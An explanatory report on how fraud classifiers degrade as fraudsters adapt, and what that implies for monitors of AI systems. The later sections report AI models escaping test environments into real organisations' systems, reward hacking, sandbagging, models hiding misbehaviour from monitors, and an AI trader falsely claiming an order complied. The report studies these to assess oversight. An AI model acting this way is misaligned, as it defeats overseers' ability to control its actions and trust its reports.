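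*How payments fraud is growing in scale and sophistication* (Beller, 2026), an article on Mastercard's website, summarises research by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. Recorded Future found that the number of stolen card records for sale fell by almost 20% in 2025, and that tools for stealing one-time passwords were becoming easier to get. The article gives one observed example of criminals using AI, in which they used a marketing platform to choose their victims.

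## Tests of countermeasures

Frequent retraining, or a separate classifier trained on investigators' feedback, helps a bank catch up with fraud it has already seen. A bank that expects fraudsters to respond can also train on simulated attacks, use information that fraudsters can't easily change, audit payments that the classifier passed, or make risky payments harder and slower to complete.

### Training on simulated attacks

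Adversarial training addresses targeted evasion. An ordinary classifier learns the parameters θ that minimise its average loss L on recorded examples. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the most damaging change δ that an attacker could make:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. In practice, a program attacks the current model, trains it on the altered examples with their correct labels, and then attacks the updated model. If Δ omits a change that fraudsters can make, the program does not train the model on it.

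For card payments, Δ should contain changes to the payment itself, not to the aggregated features. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Romano and colleagues (2023) built a training loop that carries each attack through the feature calculations, and tested it on real card-fraud data. Several of them work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to a detector of money laundering in networks of transfers in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*. In their main experiment, a launderer who knew the detector's exact parameters could redirect illicit transfers to other accounts involved in laundering, but couldn't change the sender, amount or time. On two simulated datasets from IBM, redirecting half of the illicit transfers cut the area under the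 detector's precision-recall curve by up to a fifth, while redirecting 5% or less cut it by under 5%.

The researchers then trained the detector against attacks that redirected 20% of the illicit transfers. Even when the launderer redirected half of them, this detector's performance fell only about as much as the original detector's did under random redirection. Performance on unaltered data changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

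The defence recovered less in a test that was easier to control, where the detector had to recognise 11 patterns in artificial networks. An attack on 10% of the links reduced the undefended detector's average score from 99% to 80%. The defended detectors scored about 88%, so training recovered roughly two-fifths of the loss.

Adversarial training lowered performance on unaltered data more when it had to defend against a wider range of changes. When the attacker could redirect any transaction to any account, the loss was 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of the four datasets, the defended detector did worse than the original until the attacker redirected more than 2% of all transactions.

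Heijmans and colleagues tested the defended detectors on new attacks, which the program optimised against the detectors' own parameters. But the program used the same attack algorithm as in training, and it again changed the recipient of a transfer. The tests didn't include launderers who split transfers or alter amounts and times, as Chen and colleagues' money-laundering editor did.

### When the attack changes

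Tabular foundation models learn from many artificial tables in advance. To classify a new case, they read a set of labelled examples, called the context, without further training. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) hardened two of these models by replacing examples in the context with versions altered by an attack. They used data on phishing addresses, loans and hospital patients, but no payments.

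One attack follows the model's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input raise its loss fastest. A stronger attack starts the same way and then runs MOEVA, a genetic search. The table shows the share of positive cases (the class under attack) that the model TabPFNv2 still classified correctly.

| Attack used to harden the model | Phishing: no attack | Phishing: weaker attack | Phishing: stronger attack | Loans: no attack | Loans: weaker attack | Loans: stronger attack |
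|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| Weaker | 95.6% | 94.7% | 25.9% | 55.8% | 42.0% | 14.7% |
| Stronger | 96.2% | 96.1% | 69.4% | 60.4% | 49.3% | 41.2% |

On the phishing data, hardening against the weaker attack almost eliminated the damage from that attack but gave almost no protection against the stronger one. A company that tested only with the attack it had trained on would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Lending Club loans, where training helped most when the test attack came from the same family as the training attack.

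Even the stronger attack predated the defence and wasn't designed to exploit it. The researchers didn't look for weaknesses specific to a context full of attacked examples. Their attacks could make larger changes at test time than during training, which made the test somewhat harder.

Djilani and colleagues conclude that hardening had little effect on ordinary data, but the effect on genuine customers looks larger when measured by false positives than by accuracy. On the phishing data, hardening TabPFNv2 against the stronger attack lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 95.3% and precision from 96.1% to 94.5%. Because about half the addresses were genuine, the drop in precision implies that the false-positive rate rose from 3.9% to 5.6%, an increase of over 40%, which a bank would notice.

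Standard adversarial training of other neural networks gave erratic results on the loan data. TabTransformer improved from 5.6% to 69.9% under the stronger attack, but STG fell from 66.0% to 16.7% without any attack, and TabNet no longer detected any positive cases.

Neither Heijmans and colleagues nor Djilani and colleagues hardened any tree-based classifiers, although Zeng and colleagues point out that fraud detection still relies heavily on them. The random forest that held up best against FRAUD-RLA had no adversarial training.

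### Signals that are harder to fake

When fraudsters imitate legitimate transactions, they limit how much fraud a classifier can detect. New features can raise that limit, but better training can't. Useful additions include the device, the network address, links between accounts and merchants, and a longer payment history.

*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from Ant International. After a payment was rejected, someone tried a different card from the same device and network address, and that payment also failed. The person then changed the card and the device but kept the network address, and the third payment succeeded, two minutes after the first. A classifier that used only the third payment's data would detect a new card on a new device, while one that linked payments by network address could detect that this was a third attempt.

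The example came from a cluster of 374 histories, most of them labelled as evasion or as legitimate behaviour resembling it. Within the cluster, 95.6% of the examined retries stayed with the same merchant, and the median gap between attempts was 4.8 minutes. Outside it, the figures were 70.7% and 22.8 hours. This is field evidence of trial and error against a live system, but a person could do it by hand, and nothing suggests a generative model was involved. Honest customers also try another card when one fails, so a bank that blocked every quick retry would turn some of them away.

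TRIDENT-Seq learns from payment histories before it sees any fraud labels. During this pretraining, it reads the older 60% of a history and picks the true continuation from several candidates. If the candidates differ in how many payments they contain, the model can choose by volume alone. The researchers therefore used candidates with similar payment counts, amounts and timing, which pushed the model to learn finer habits, such as how often someone switches cards. For a digital-wallet business, the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores then included 24.6% of the fraud, compared with 5.6% when the candidates were random. Each figure comes from a single training run.

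Pretraining also reduced the number of labels the model needed. With 76 labelled frauds, it caught 27.8% of fraud within the same 0.5%, while the same network without pretraining caught 10.4% using all 732. A bank with such a model might adapt sooner when fraud changes, because it wouldn't have to wait for as many labels. But the experiment doesn't test this directly, because the 76 were a random sample of known frauds, not the first examples of a new method.

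Fraudsters can avoid a model of this kind by using accounts with no past. At Ant's business serving small merchants, 76.9% of payments had no history for the model to use. The other 23.1% accounted for 85.5% of the risk, so the model was still useful, but that share could fall if fraudsters moved to new accounts. They could also build up a routine history before committing fraud. Ant's analysts labelled some histories as this kind of "account warming", but the paper gives no separate detection rate for them.

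In the report on the larger Antom model, Han and colleagues tested what each source of information contributed by removing one at a time.

| Information available to the model | Fraud caught in the top 0.5% |
|---|---|
| Histories, links between users and ordinary features | 10.1% |
| Without links | 5.5% |
| Without ordinary features | 4.4% |
| Without histories | 1.8% |
| Ordinary features only | 0.3% |

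Histories evidently helped most, but the size of the gain is doubtful. The version with only ordinary features did worse than chance, since picking 0.5% of payments at random would catch 0.5% of fraud. It was probably a poor model, and comparison with a weak baseline exaggerates the value of the other information. The top figure also varied by about three points between runs.

### Live tests by payment companies

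The two papers from Ant report the same live test, with identical figures, under different model names, so they count as one result. *TRIDENT-Seq* describes a model that uses only payment histories, while the Antom report describes one that also uses ordinary features and links between users. Because these descriptions differ, the test can't show which signals produced the improvement. All the figures come from the company itself.

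In a test designed better than most, Ant randomly divided about 28.2 million transactions among three models. For the first eight weeks, the models scored small merchants' payments without intervening. In that stage, as described earlier, the new model found about four times as much fraud as the older decision-tree model. For the next ten weeks, each model acted on the 0.5% of payments it scored as riskiest. The new model's chargeback rate, the share of payment value reversed after disputes, was 28% lower than the older model's (95% confidence interval: 11% to 42%).

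Detection improved fourfold, but losses fell by only about a quarter because most fraud still got past the better model. If one model stops 7.4% of fraud and the other stops 29.8%, the share that gets through falls from 92.6% to 70.2%. This is a reduction of 24%, close to the measured reduction in losses.

Because the models intervened equally often, the new one shouldn't have burdened genuine customers more, but the burden could still be large. If one payment in a thousand were fraudulent, intervening in 0.5% of a million payments would stop 298 frauds and affect 4,702 genuine payments, or about 16 for each fraud caught. Ant monitored how many genuine payments it declined, but Han and colleagues don't report the numbers.

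The test also gave fraudsters little chance to adapt to the new model. Each model handled only about a tenth of the platform's traffic, so most of the rejections a gang could learn from would have come from other models. The new model's advantage might shrink once it handled all the traffic, and the published totals don't show whether that advantage changed during the ten weeks.

Other companies' results have similar limits. In May 2025, Stripe announced a foundation model trained on tens of billions of transactions. The company said the model had raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64% "practically overnight". In card testing, thieves make many small payments to find out which stolen cards work. The 64% is a relative increase, from 59% to 97%, according to *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Stripe's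 announcement gives no false-positive rate, and an overnight gain doesn't show how thieves responded over the following months.

Visa's *TREASURE* (2025) can process up to 512 payments at once, more than two years of history for most cardholders. Its developers sampled about six billion transactions from 30 million cardholders, and were still working towards full deployment when they published. The data end on November 30, 2022, so the model wasn't tested on fraud that uses newer generative models. In *FraudTransformer* (2025), a project involving the bank HSBC, Aminian, Wong and colleagues found that a sequence model beat logistic regression and two kinds of boosted trees on tens of millions of records. It also beat versions of itself that lacked either the timing or the order of events. This supports using transaction histories, but again no fraudster was trying to evade the new model.

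### Random audits

A random audit avoids the selection bias in investigators' labels because it gives every unflagged payment the same chance q of a check. If M frauds went unflagged and the audit finds K of them, then

E[K] = qM

so K/q gives the right answer on average. A fraudster who fools the classifier is no less likely to face the audit.

If a bank checks 3,000 random unflagged payments and finds no fraud, it can be 95% confident that the fraud rate among such payments is below about 0.1%. With a true fraud rate of p, the chance of finding no fraud is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.001. For a sample of n payments with no fraud, the limit is roughly 3/n.

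A classifier can meet a limit of 0.1% and still miss a large share of fraud. In the earlier example, the classifier caught 1,600 of 2,000 frauds among a million payments. The 400 it missed were only 0.04% of the unflagged payments, so an audit of 3,000 unflagged payments would find none of them about 30% of the time. An audit that found no fraud would show only that the classifier missed fewer than about 1,000 frauds, and so caught at least 62%. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would require checking 30,000 payments and finding no fraud.

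A clean audit also has no detection rate, because dividing the frauds caught in the sample by the frauds present gives 0/0. Prati and de Faria warn that monitoring software often fills in 0 or 1 in this case, which makes performance appear to jump. They recommend reporting no value.

At ten minutes each, the audit's 3,000 checks would take 500 hours. The investigators in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' study could check 100 cards a day, so they would need 30 days. If they dropped their ordinary alerts to make time, and 37% of those alerts would have led to defrauded cards, about 1,100 defrauded cards would go unchecked. Nearly everyone they called for the audit would be a genuine customer.

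A bank can save effort by auditing payments with some scores more heavily, as long as it knows each payment's chance of selection and, when estimating total missed fraud, counts each fraud it finds as one divided by that chance. If 300 of the 400 missed frauds are among the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged payments, checking a random 1,500 of those would find about nine frauds, whereas 3,000 checks spread evenly across all unflagged payments would find about one. The bank would still need to check some low-scoring payments, because the best imitations of legitimate payments get low scores.

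Customers eventually report many missed frauds, so an audit is most valuable for early warning and for frauds with no victim to report them, such as synthetic identities. Investigators also find these frauds hard to recognise. If they recognise only half of the frauds they check, an audit of 3,000 transactions that finds no fraud puts the upper limit on the rate of missed fraud at 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

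To audit payments it would normally block, the bank has to let some through. In the same example, about 62% of flagged payments are fraudulent. To estimate that share to within five percentage points, the bank would have to release about 360 flagged payments. About 220 of them would be fraudulent, which at €100 each would cost €22,000. The other 140 or so customers would benefit because their genuine payments would go through.

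The first stage of Ant's test for small merchants worked much like this, but it covered every payment in the test instead of a small sample. None of the three models intervened, so none influenced which outcomes became known. This would have let through about 8% more fraud than letting the old model act, and 42% more than letting the new model act. The extra fraud from letting payments through grows as the classifier improves, which is a good reason to keep the sample small.

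The bank must also wait for the results. Of the fraud labels for Ant's April and May 2026 transactions that had arrived by late October, 66% arrived within 30 days, 86% within 60 and 98% within 120. An audit that relied on customers' reports and stopped after a month would miss about a third of the fraud.

### Extra checks and delays

Banks can also cut losses without changing the classifier, by asking for further proof of identity when a payment looks risky. If the classifier flags 80% of frauds and the check stops 90% of those, the bank prevents 72% of all fraud (0.8 × 0.9). Genuine customers can pass the check and complete their purchases, which inconveniences them less than a refusal, although some will give up.

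European statistics suggest that strong customer authentication reduces card fraud. The EBA and the ECB have found much higher card fraud rates when the other party is outside the European Economic Area, where this authentication may not be required. But these payments also differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to authentication.

Generated voices and faces reduce v, the share of flagged frauds that the check stops. If cloned voices lowered v from 90% to 60%, the bank would prevent only 48% of fraud, although its classifier flagged as much as before. Among 1,600 flagged frauds, the number that passed the check and could enter the training data labeled as genuine would rise from 160 to 640. These rates are illustrative. FinCEN's alert and the cloned-voice theft in the United Arab Emirates show that such deception can succeed, but neither gives a success rate.

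A check based on a device the customer registered long ago doesn't depend on recognising a voice or face. It still fails if a fraudster persuades the customer to approve the payment, or if the customer makes the payment willingly.

A delay can help in those cases by giving the customer time to discover the deception. If victims of suspicious transfers noticed the fraud as quickly as the bank in Nguyen and colleagues' study blocked defrauded cards, a one-hour hold would stop about 1% of the fraud it covered and a one-day hold about 30%. These estimates are probably too high, since some victims notice only when money leaves their account.

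Holding flagged payments delays many genuine ones. Out of a million payments, 2,000 of them fraudulent, a classifier with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% would hold 1,600 frauds and 9,980 genuine payments. If a day's delay exposed 30% of the held frauds, the bank would stop 480 of them and delay about 21 genuine payments for each fraud stopped. Shops can't usually wait a day for a card payment, so holds suit bank transfers better, especially those to new recipients.

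Jagtiani and colleagues claim that deepfake frauds can finish in under 90 minutes, so holding a transaction for several hours may help, but only if the victim uses that time to check the story with someone else. A victim who spends the delay talking to the fraudster may become more convinced, since fraudsters in Ren and colleagues' simulation succeeded far more often in long conversations than in short ones.

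## What the fraud evidence suggests about monitors of AI systems

AI companies have a version of the banks' problem. They run AI monitors, which are classifiers or models that flag harmful actions or outputs by another AI system. Some check customers' conversations for misuse. Others check the work of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision.

The argument for applying the fraud evidence to these monitors has four premises:

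1. Harmful actions are rare.
2. People can review only a small share of all actions.
3. The truth about unflagged actions arrives late or never.
4. The people or systems being watched may adapt to the monitor.

If all four premises hold, a monitor of an AI system can get worse while its operator's performance figures stay the same, as a fraud classifier can. AI companies have published enough to check the premises. The conclusion rests on analogy, because the evidence that detection degrades comes from payment fraud.

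### Rare harm and scarce reviewers

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

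That search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a fourth case in August and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access sent 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million transcripts. The scan covered one kind of incident, so other kinds of harm may be more common.

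Harm is common in some of the settings that AI monitors cover. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged over 10% of the environments (practice tasks) in its training mix during a month-long freeze in spring 2026. The problems ranged from broken tasks to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. A monitor of training environments therefore has many positive cases to learn from, unlike a monitor that looks for break-ins.

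The second premise, limited review, clearly holds. One person spending ten minutes on each of the 9.2 million escalated transcripts would have needed more than 750 working years. A human also had to judge each flagged training environment, and Anthropic says that problems started to outpace its ability to filter or fix them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer.

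Wrongly dismissing a flag matters more than missing an alert because it can corrupt the training labels, as an investigator's mistake can at a bank. A company that tunes its monitor on reviewers' verdicts would train it to ignore the flaws they dismissed. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### Harm that nobody reports

Most fraud victims who complain do so within a few months, but harm by an AI system has no comparable reporting period. The fourth incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The review that found the first three began only because another company had disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic then notified the affected organisations, whereas in card fraud the victim usually notifies the bank.

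Those incidents left traces on other organisations' computers, but some of the harms that worry AI companies would leave much less evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) lists the ways a model with access to the company's systems might cause serious harm. One is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does safety research a little worse than it could. A disappointing experiment has no victim to dispute it, and researchers would probably blame it on a bad idea.

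The closest match in fraud to sabotaged research is a synthetic identity's bust-out that the lender records as bad debt. The loss isn't counted as missed fraud, so the classifier's measured detection rate stays high. An AI monitor's measured detection rate would stay high for the same reason if sabotaged research were recorded as honest failure.

A monitor can also miss harm because it isn't running. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that classifiers meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the company's report. A lack of alerts can mean either that the monitor is off or that it has nothing to find. If a bank's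 fraud classifier were switched off, however, customers would alert the bank by disputing payments within days.

### Auditing for one harmful action in 100,000

A random audit avoids the bias in flagged cases, but it struggles when harm is very rare. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful and reviewers check 1,000 random actions a day. They expect to find

1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01 harmful actions a day

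or one every 100 days on average. The wait varies a lot. The chance of finding nothing in 100 days is 37%, and it is still 5% after 300 days. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions they read, the average wait doubles to 200 days.

If the system takes ten million actions a day and 100 of them are harmful, about 10,000 harmful actions happen in the roughly 100 days it takes to find one.

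The audit is even less useful for noticing that a monitor has degraded. If the monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions, it misses 20 a day, and checking 1,000 unflagged actions a day finds one every 500 days on average. If the detection rate falls to 60%, the monitor misses 40 a day and the audit finds one every 250 days. Over nearly three years, the operator would expect to find four missed actions instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance.

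Looking at the results every day can also invalidate the usual limit of 3/n after n clean checks. That limit assumes the operator chose n in advance, but an operator who looks daily may stop when the results look good. Solozobov points to confidence sequences, a newer kind of statistical limit that stays valid however often someone looks.

Audits find incidents much faster when they target the right transcripts. At the rate in Anthropic's wide search, auditing 1,000 random transcripts a day would turn up one incident about every 330 years. Among the 141,000 transcripts in the first search, which contained three incidents, the same effort would turn one up about every 47 days. But the fourth incident wasn't among those transcripts. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the agent missed some. Because a targeted audit misses any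 incident in the transcripts it doesn't select, an operator should keep some of its checks fully random.

AI companies have a large advantage over banks because a transcript often contains the harmful act itself. A convincing fraudulent payment looks genuine in the bank's records, so the bank usually has to ask the cardholder whether they made it. An AI company can reread its transcripts months later with a better monitor. Anthropic reviewed 481 million transcripts this way. Rereading works less well for harms that depend on facts outside the transcript, such as whether a model could have done better research.

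### Who adapts, and how

When people misuse an AI system, the fourth premise applies almost exactly as it does in fraud. They can open new accounts, see which requests the system refuses and try again.

Unlike a card thief, who can learn from a declined payment, a deployed model normally can't learn from a blocked action because it doesn't remember one session in the next. But if a monitor's verdict affects the reward during training, the model can learn whatever behaviour the monitor fails to flag, whether or not it is trying to avoid detection. The gangs described earlier would find a classifier's weak spots in the same way, by keeping only the routines that worked.

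When Anthropic put a classifier for escape attempts into its training environments, it modified the classifier so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. It tries hard to avoid this because monitors read that reasoning, and training on it could teach a model to hide it.

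More worryingly, a model might behave well because it expects misbehavior to be caught. The *Alignment Risk Update* says that such a model might do nothing harmful, or act only in ways that stay unnoticed for many months, so a clean record would be weak evidence of good intentions. Anthropic considered this very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, which it released before the update. Lenders have seen this pattern many times with synthetic identities, but for AI systems it remains a hypothesis.

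### Many fraudsters, many copies

A bank faces thousands of fraudsters who mostly act independently, so their successes and failures average out. If 1,000 of them each have a 20% chance of getting past the classifier, about 200 will succeed, and the number will rarely fall outside 175 to 225.

Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model attempt the same harmful action in the same way, and the operator believes there is a 20% chance that its monitor misses that kind of action. The expected number of misses is still 200, but the monitor will probably catch nearly all of the attempts, with a 20% chance that it catches nearly none. An average detection rate does not show this risk. Real copies receive different instructions and do different work, so their behaviour would be less uniform than in this example.

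Similar behaviour across copies also helps the operator. A bank that catches one gang learns little about the next, but an operator that confirms one case of harm by a model knows what to search for in every other copy's records, and a single fix can reach all of them. Anthropic's four incidents all took place in tests built by the same outside partner, where Claude had been told that it had no internet access but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

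In laboratory tests, most altered frauds that fooled one classifier also fooled another trained on the same payments. Likewise, a model that monitors copies of itself or of a closely related model may share their blind spots. An operator that wants an independent check would do better with a monitor trained on different data and, ideally, built by different people.

### What an operator can do that a bank can't

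Unlike a bank, which first encounters a fraudster when the fraud begins, an AI company can test a model for months before releasing it, record everything it does, and decide which tools and information it gets.

In testing, the operator can measure its monitor directly by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor flags. If the monitor catches 320 of 400 planted cases, its detection rate on cases of that kind is 80%, give or take about four points. The audit described above couldn't measure that rate in several years. But the result applies only to the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant, and a classifier hardened against one attack can fail almost completely against a stronger one.

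Companies can make planted cases more realistic by training a model to misbehave. Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attacked simulated outside systems, while the company's released models did not misbehave as much. Anthropic used the experiment to study the causes of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. A model like this could also generate test cases for a monitor without anyone writing them by hand.

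The operator of an AI system can also intervene earlier than a bank whose classifier runs after authorisation. Anthropic's new classifier for test environments checks an action before it runs. If it detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task removes the chance to retry, which a fraudster with several cards usually has.

These advantages have limits. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. METR (2026) raised this concern in March about an earlier Anthropic assessment, and the company's August report lists it among the limitations. Operators also don't always use the control they have. Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of test transcripts. It has since extended its offline monitoring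 to most other internal use of its most capable agents.

### How companies evaluate the monitors they use

Few evaluations of deployed monitors have been published, and they often rely on labels from another monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding, recording whether the request might be harmful, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should look. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

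A 1% false-positive rate is high if harm is rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful. Self-assessment would flag 78 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Reviewers therefore need the priority score to decide where to start.

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it isn't a detection rate in the sense used for fraud. Harm that both systems miss doesn't lower it. If the stronger classifier found 70% of all harmful conversations and self-assessment found nothing beyond those, self-assessment's true detection rate would be 0.7 × 0.78, or about 55%. The real figure could be higher, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. A bank would have the same problem if it tested its classifier only against a second classifier and had no fraud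 reports from customers.

As of April, Anthropic had measured other parts of its monitoring less thoroughly. The *Alignment Risk Update* says the company had not quantified how well its checks on training environments worked. It had tested one key component of its training monitor against deliberate attempts to defeat it, and three days after publication it amended the document to clarify that the test didn't cover the whole system. The update also discloses errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant risks with that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

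Outside reviewers have begun to examine such claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to be good at pursuing hidden aims undetected. The report expresses less confidence in the company's defences. If a model had severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about, it rates them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

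METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

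Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their reasoning matches a lesson from the British fraud statistics, where stable losses couldn't show whether classifiers had degraded. Low harm from today's AI models is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the monitors are good or that the models couldn't have done much damage anyway. If the models couldn't have done much damage, the record so far is weak evidence of how the monitors will perform with more capable models.

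METR has also examined a monitor more directly. *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a pilot stress test of OpenAI's system uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

### Language models as market monitors

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between AI monitors and a conventional classifier, using simulated financial markets. It tested whether four language models could identify market manipulation, such as placing large orders and cancelling them to mislead other traders. Each model received a marked transaction, with up to four transactions on either side, and had to classify whether the marked one belonged to a manipulative pattern. Half of the 900 marked transactions were manipulative.

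The researchers gave the same information to a set of hand-written rules and to a logistic regression trained on 900 other labelled examples. They also ran the language models twice, once with account names that hinted at each trader's role and once with neutral names.

| Monitor | Detection rate | Precision | F1, neutral names | F1, revealing names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.9% | 62.6% | 60.6% | 68.6% |
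| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% | 61.6% | 62.4% | 80.6% |
| Claude Fable | 75.3% | 75.1% | 70.0% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.7% | 59.5% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| Hand-written rules | 72.2% | 79.7% | 70.0% | – |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% | – |

The detection rates and precision were measured with neutral names. Replacing revealing names with neutral ones lowered F1 by 8 to 18 points, although the transactions were identical. The models had evidently relied on a clue that a real manipulator could easily change. AI monitors, like fraud classifiers, should be harder to fool when they rely on information that the party being monitored can't choose.

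The logistic regression's lead over the language models depends partly on the test setup. It had labelled examples from the same simulator, while the language models had none, and it scored 100% on two of the five kinds of manipulation, which suggests that the simulator's patterns were easy to learn. Some labels also depended on details missing from the monitors' input. A company with plenty of labels for a known kind of harm should probably train a simple classifier on them. For a new kind of harm, it would have no labels, so a language model that can follow a written description becomes more useful.

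At the settings tested, all of these monitors would raise too many false alarms to be ready for rare events. With half the cases positive, the results imply false-positive rates of roughly 10% for the logistic regression and about 25% for Claude Fable. If one transaction in 1,000 were manipulative, fewer than one in 100 of the logistic regression's alerts would be correct. An operator could raise its threshold, but it would then miss more manipulative transactions.

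Rewording and reordering the instructions, without changing the evidence, also affected Claude Fable's F1, lowering it by 8.1 points in one version and raising it by 1.9 in another. An operator that edits its monitor's instructions should therefore test the monitor again, as a bank would after releasing a new classifier.

Luo and colleagues then had the language models check 256 orders placed by an AI trader, half of which the simulated exchange had rejected for breaking a rule or exceeding the account's limits. One order shows why a monitor can't rely on the trader's explanations. The trader wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, past a daily limit of 10%, then tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule.

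When Claude Fable saw only the rules, the account and the order, it accepted 8 of the 128 orders it should have rejected. When it also saw the trader's explanation, it accepted 19. Adding an instruction to explicitly check the order reduced this to 2. Claude Fable didn't reject any acceptable orders in these three conditions. The effects were unclear for the other three models.

A persuasive explanation can't mislead a fraud classifier, because card payments don't come with one. In fraud prevention, the nearest equivalents to an AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning are the customer-service agents and refund staff who had to judge a caller's story or a photograph of a broken phone. Such a monitor may do better to decide first from the action and the records, and read the explanation afterwards.
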